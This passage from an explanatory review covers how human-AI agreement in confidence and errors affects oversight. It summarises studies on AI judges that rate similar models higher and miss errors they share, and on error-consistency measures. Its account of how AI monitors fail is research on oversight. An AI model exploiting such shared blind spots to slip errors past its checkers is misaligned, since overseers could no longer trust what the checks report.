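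The test used data from two earlier studies, one with 703 people playing a card game and one with 471 people judging paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and people's incomes. Algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster than one that didn't on every task except income, even though no dataset met that assumption perfectly. On the income task, higher AI confidence often didn't mean a higher chance of "yes". Because the learners were algorithms replaying recorded data, the result shows that alignment makes the task easier but doesn't show that people learn it faster.

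This definition doesn't require the person and the AI to be confident about the same cases. In three of the card game's four groups, the AI's confidence was statistically independent of the participants'. An AI could therefore have confidence that is easy to use and still make errors unlike the overseer's, so this kind of agreement is promising for reliance. Its connection to grain is untested. An AI's confidence might be a good guide when the cases include both burns and moles but a poor one among moles alone, and a single alignment score for all the cases might not show the difference.

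### AI judges and shared mistakes

Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another, and these overseers can also miss errors they share with the model they check. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine language models judged whether other models had answered difficult questions correctly, without access to the correct answers. The researchers measured how much more often each judge and the model it judged gave the same answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions than expected by chance given their accuracy.

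Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of that reflects accuracy, because capable models tend to resemble capable judges, but the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51 percent compared with 41). This can happen even if the judge has no preference for similar models, because a judge that makes the same error as the model it is checking will mark the wrong answer as right.

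Across 130 models, errors also became more alike as capability rose, so adding a second model as a check helps less. In Shi and colleagues' more recent data, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60, while people's errors correlated with either model's at 0.41. A human overseer can therefore still catch some errors that another capable model would miss, even when the person is no more accurate than that model.

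Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different errors (the correlation between error similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). This is compatible with the finding that shared representations help with teaching. A teacher and student can organise examples alike and still know different things, so the student can have more to learn and also be more likely to learn it.

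This evidence is all correlational and concerns AI overseers, and the similarity measure compares answers without isolating any particular grain. Human judges might show the same bias, but the study didn't include any.

### Measuring errors instead of representations

If shared errors determine what an overseer can catch, researchers could measure those directly and leave representations aside. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, make a practical case for doing so. Recording people's internal representations, for example with brain scans, is expensive, while collecting their answers is cheap. The usual score, called error consistency, is

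(observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected),

where "observed" is the share of cases on which both systems are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is the share that their accuracies would produce by chance. For a doctor and a program that are each 80 percent accurate, the expected share is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The score is −0.25 if their errors never coincide, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical.

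This score doesn't take into account what the wrong answers were. Xu and colleagues give the example of two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes them for books. Their first new measure, misclassification agreement, is how often two systems give the same wrong answer on the cases both get wrong, again corrected for chance. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of these cases and chance would produce 20 percent, the score is (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Their second measure compares which classes each system mistakes for which others, so the two systems don't need to have seen the same pictures.

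Error consistency can't distinguish cases where a person and a model give the same wrong answer from cases where they give different wrong answers. This matters to an overseer because only the same wrong answer passes unnoticed. When the answers differ, the disagreement prompts a second look even though both are wrong.

Within each image and video dataset that Xu and colleagues tested, the error measures generally correlated strongly with measures of representational similarity. The correlations were weaker when they pooled the datasets, especially for artificially distorted images. Two of the three representational measures compared the models' output probabilities, which are already close to their answers, so some correlation was almost inevitable. The third compared internal encodings. More importantly, the correlations come only from pairs of models. The researchers had people's answers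 for some datasets but not their representations, so the study doesn't show that a model with human-like errors also has human-like representations.

The error measures are better suited to judging reliance because they count the cases an overseer would miss. To learn more about grain from them, researchers could separately score shared errors that stay within a broad category, such as mistaking a bear for a cat, and those that don't, such as mistaking a bear for a book. That would test the suggestion that coarse agreement mainly removes the mistakes people find easiest to catch.

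Error measures also require enough errors to compare, and Xu and colleagues warn that these measures may be unreliable for systems with nearly perfect accuracy. A program that misjudges one mole in a thousand would have to be tested on about 50,000 labelled photographs to produce 50 errors, and only some of those would coincide with a doctor's errors. Comparing representations requires only judgements about which moles look alike, so it can be done even when the program makes no errors.
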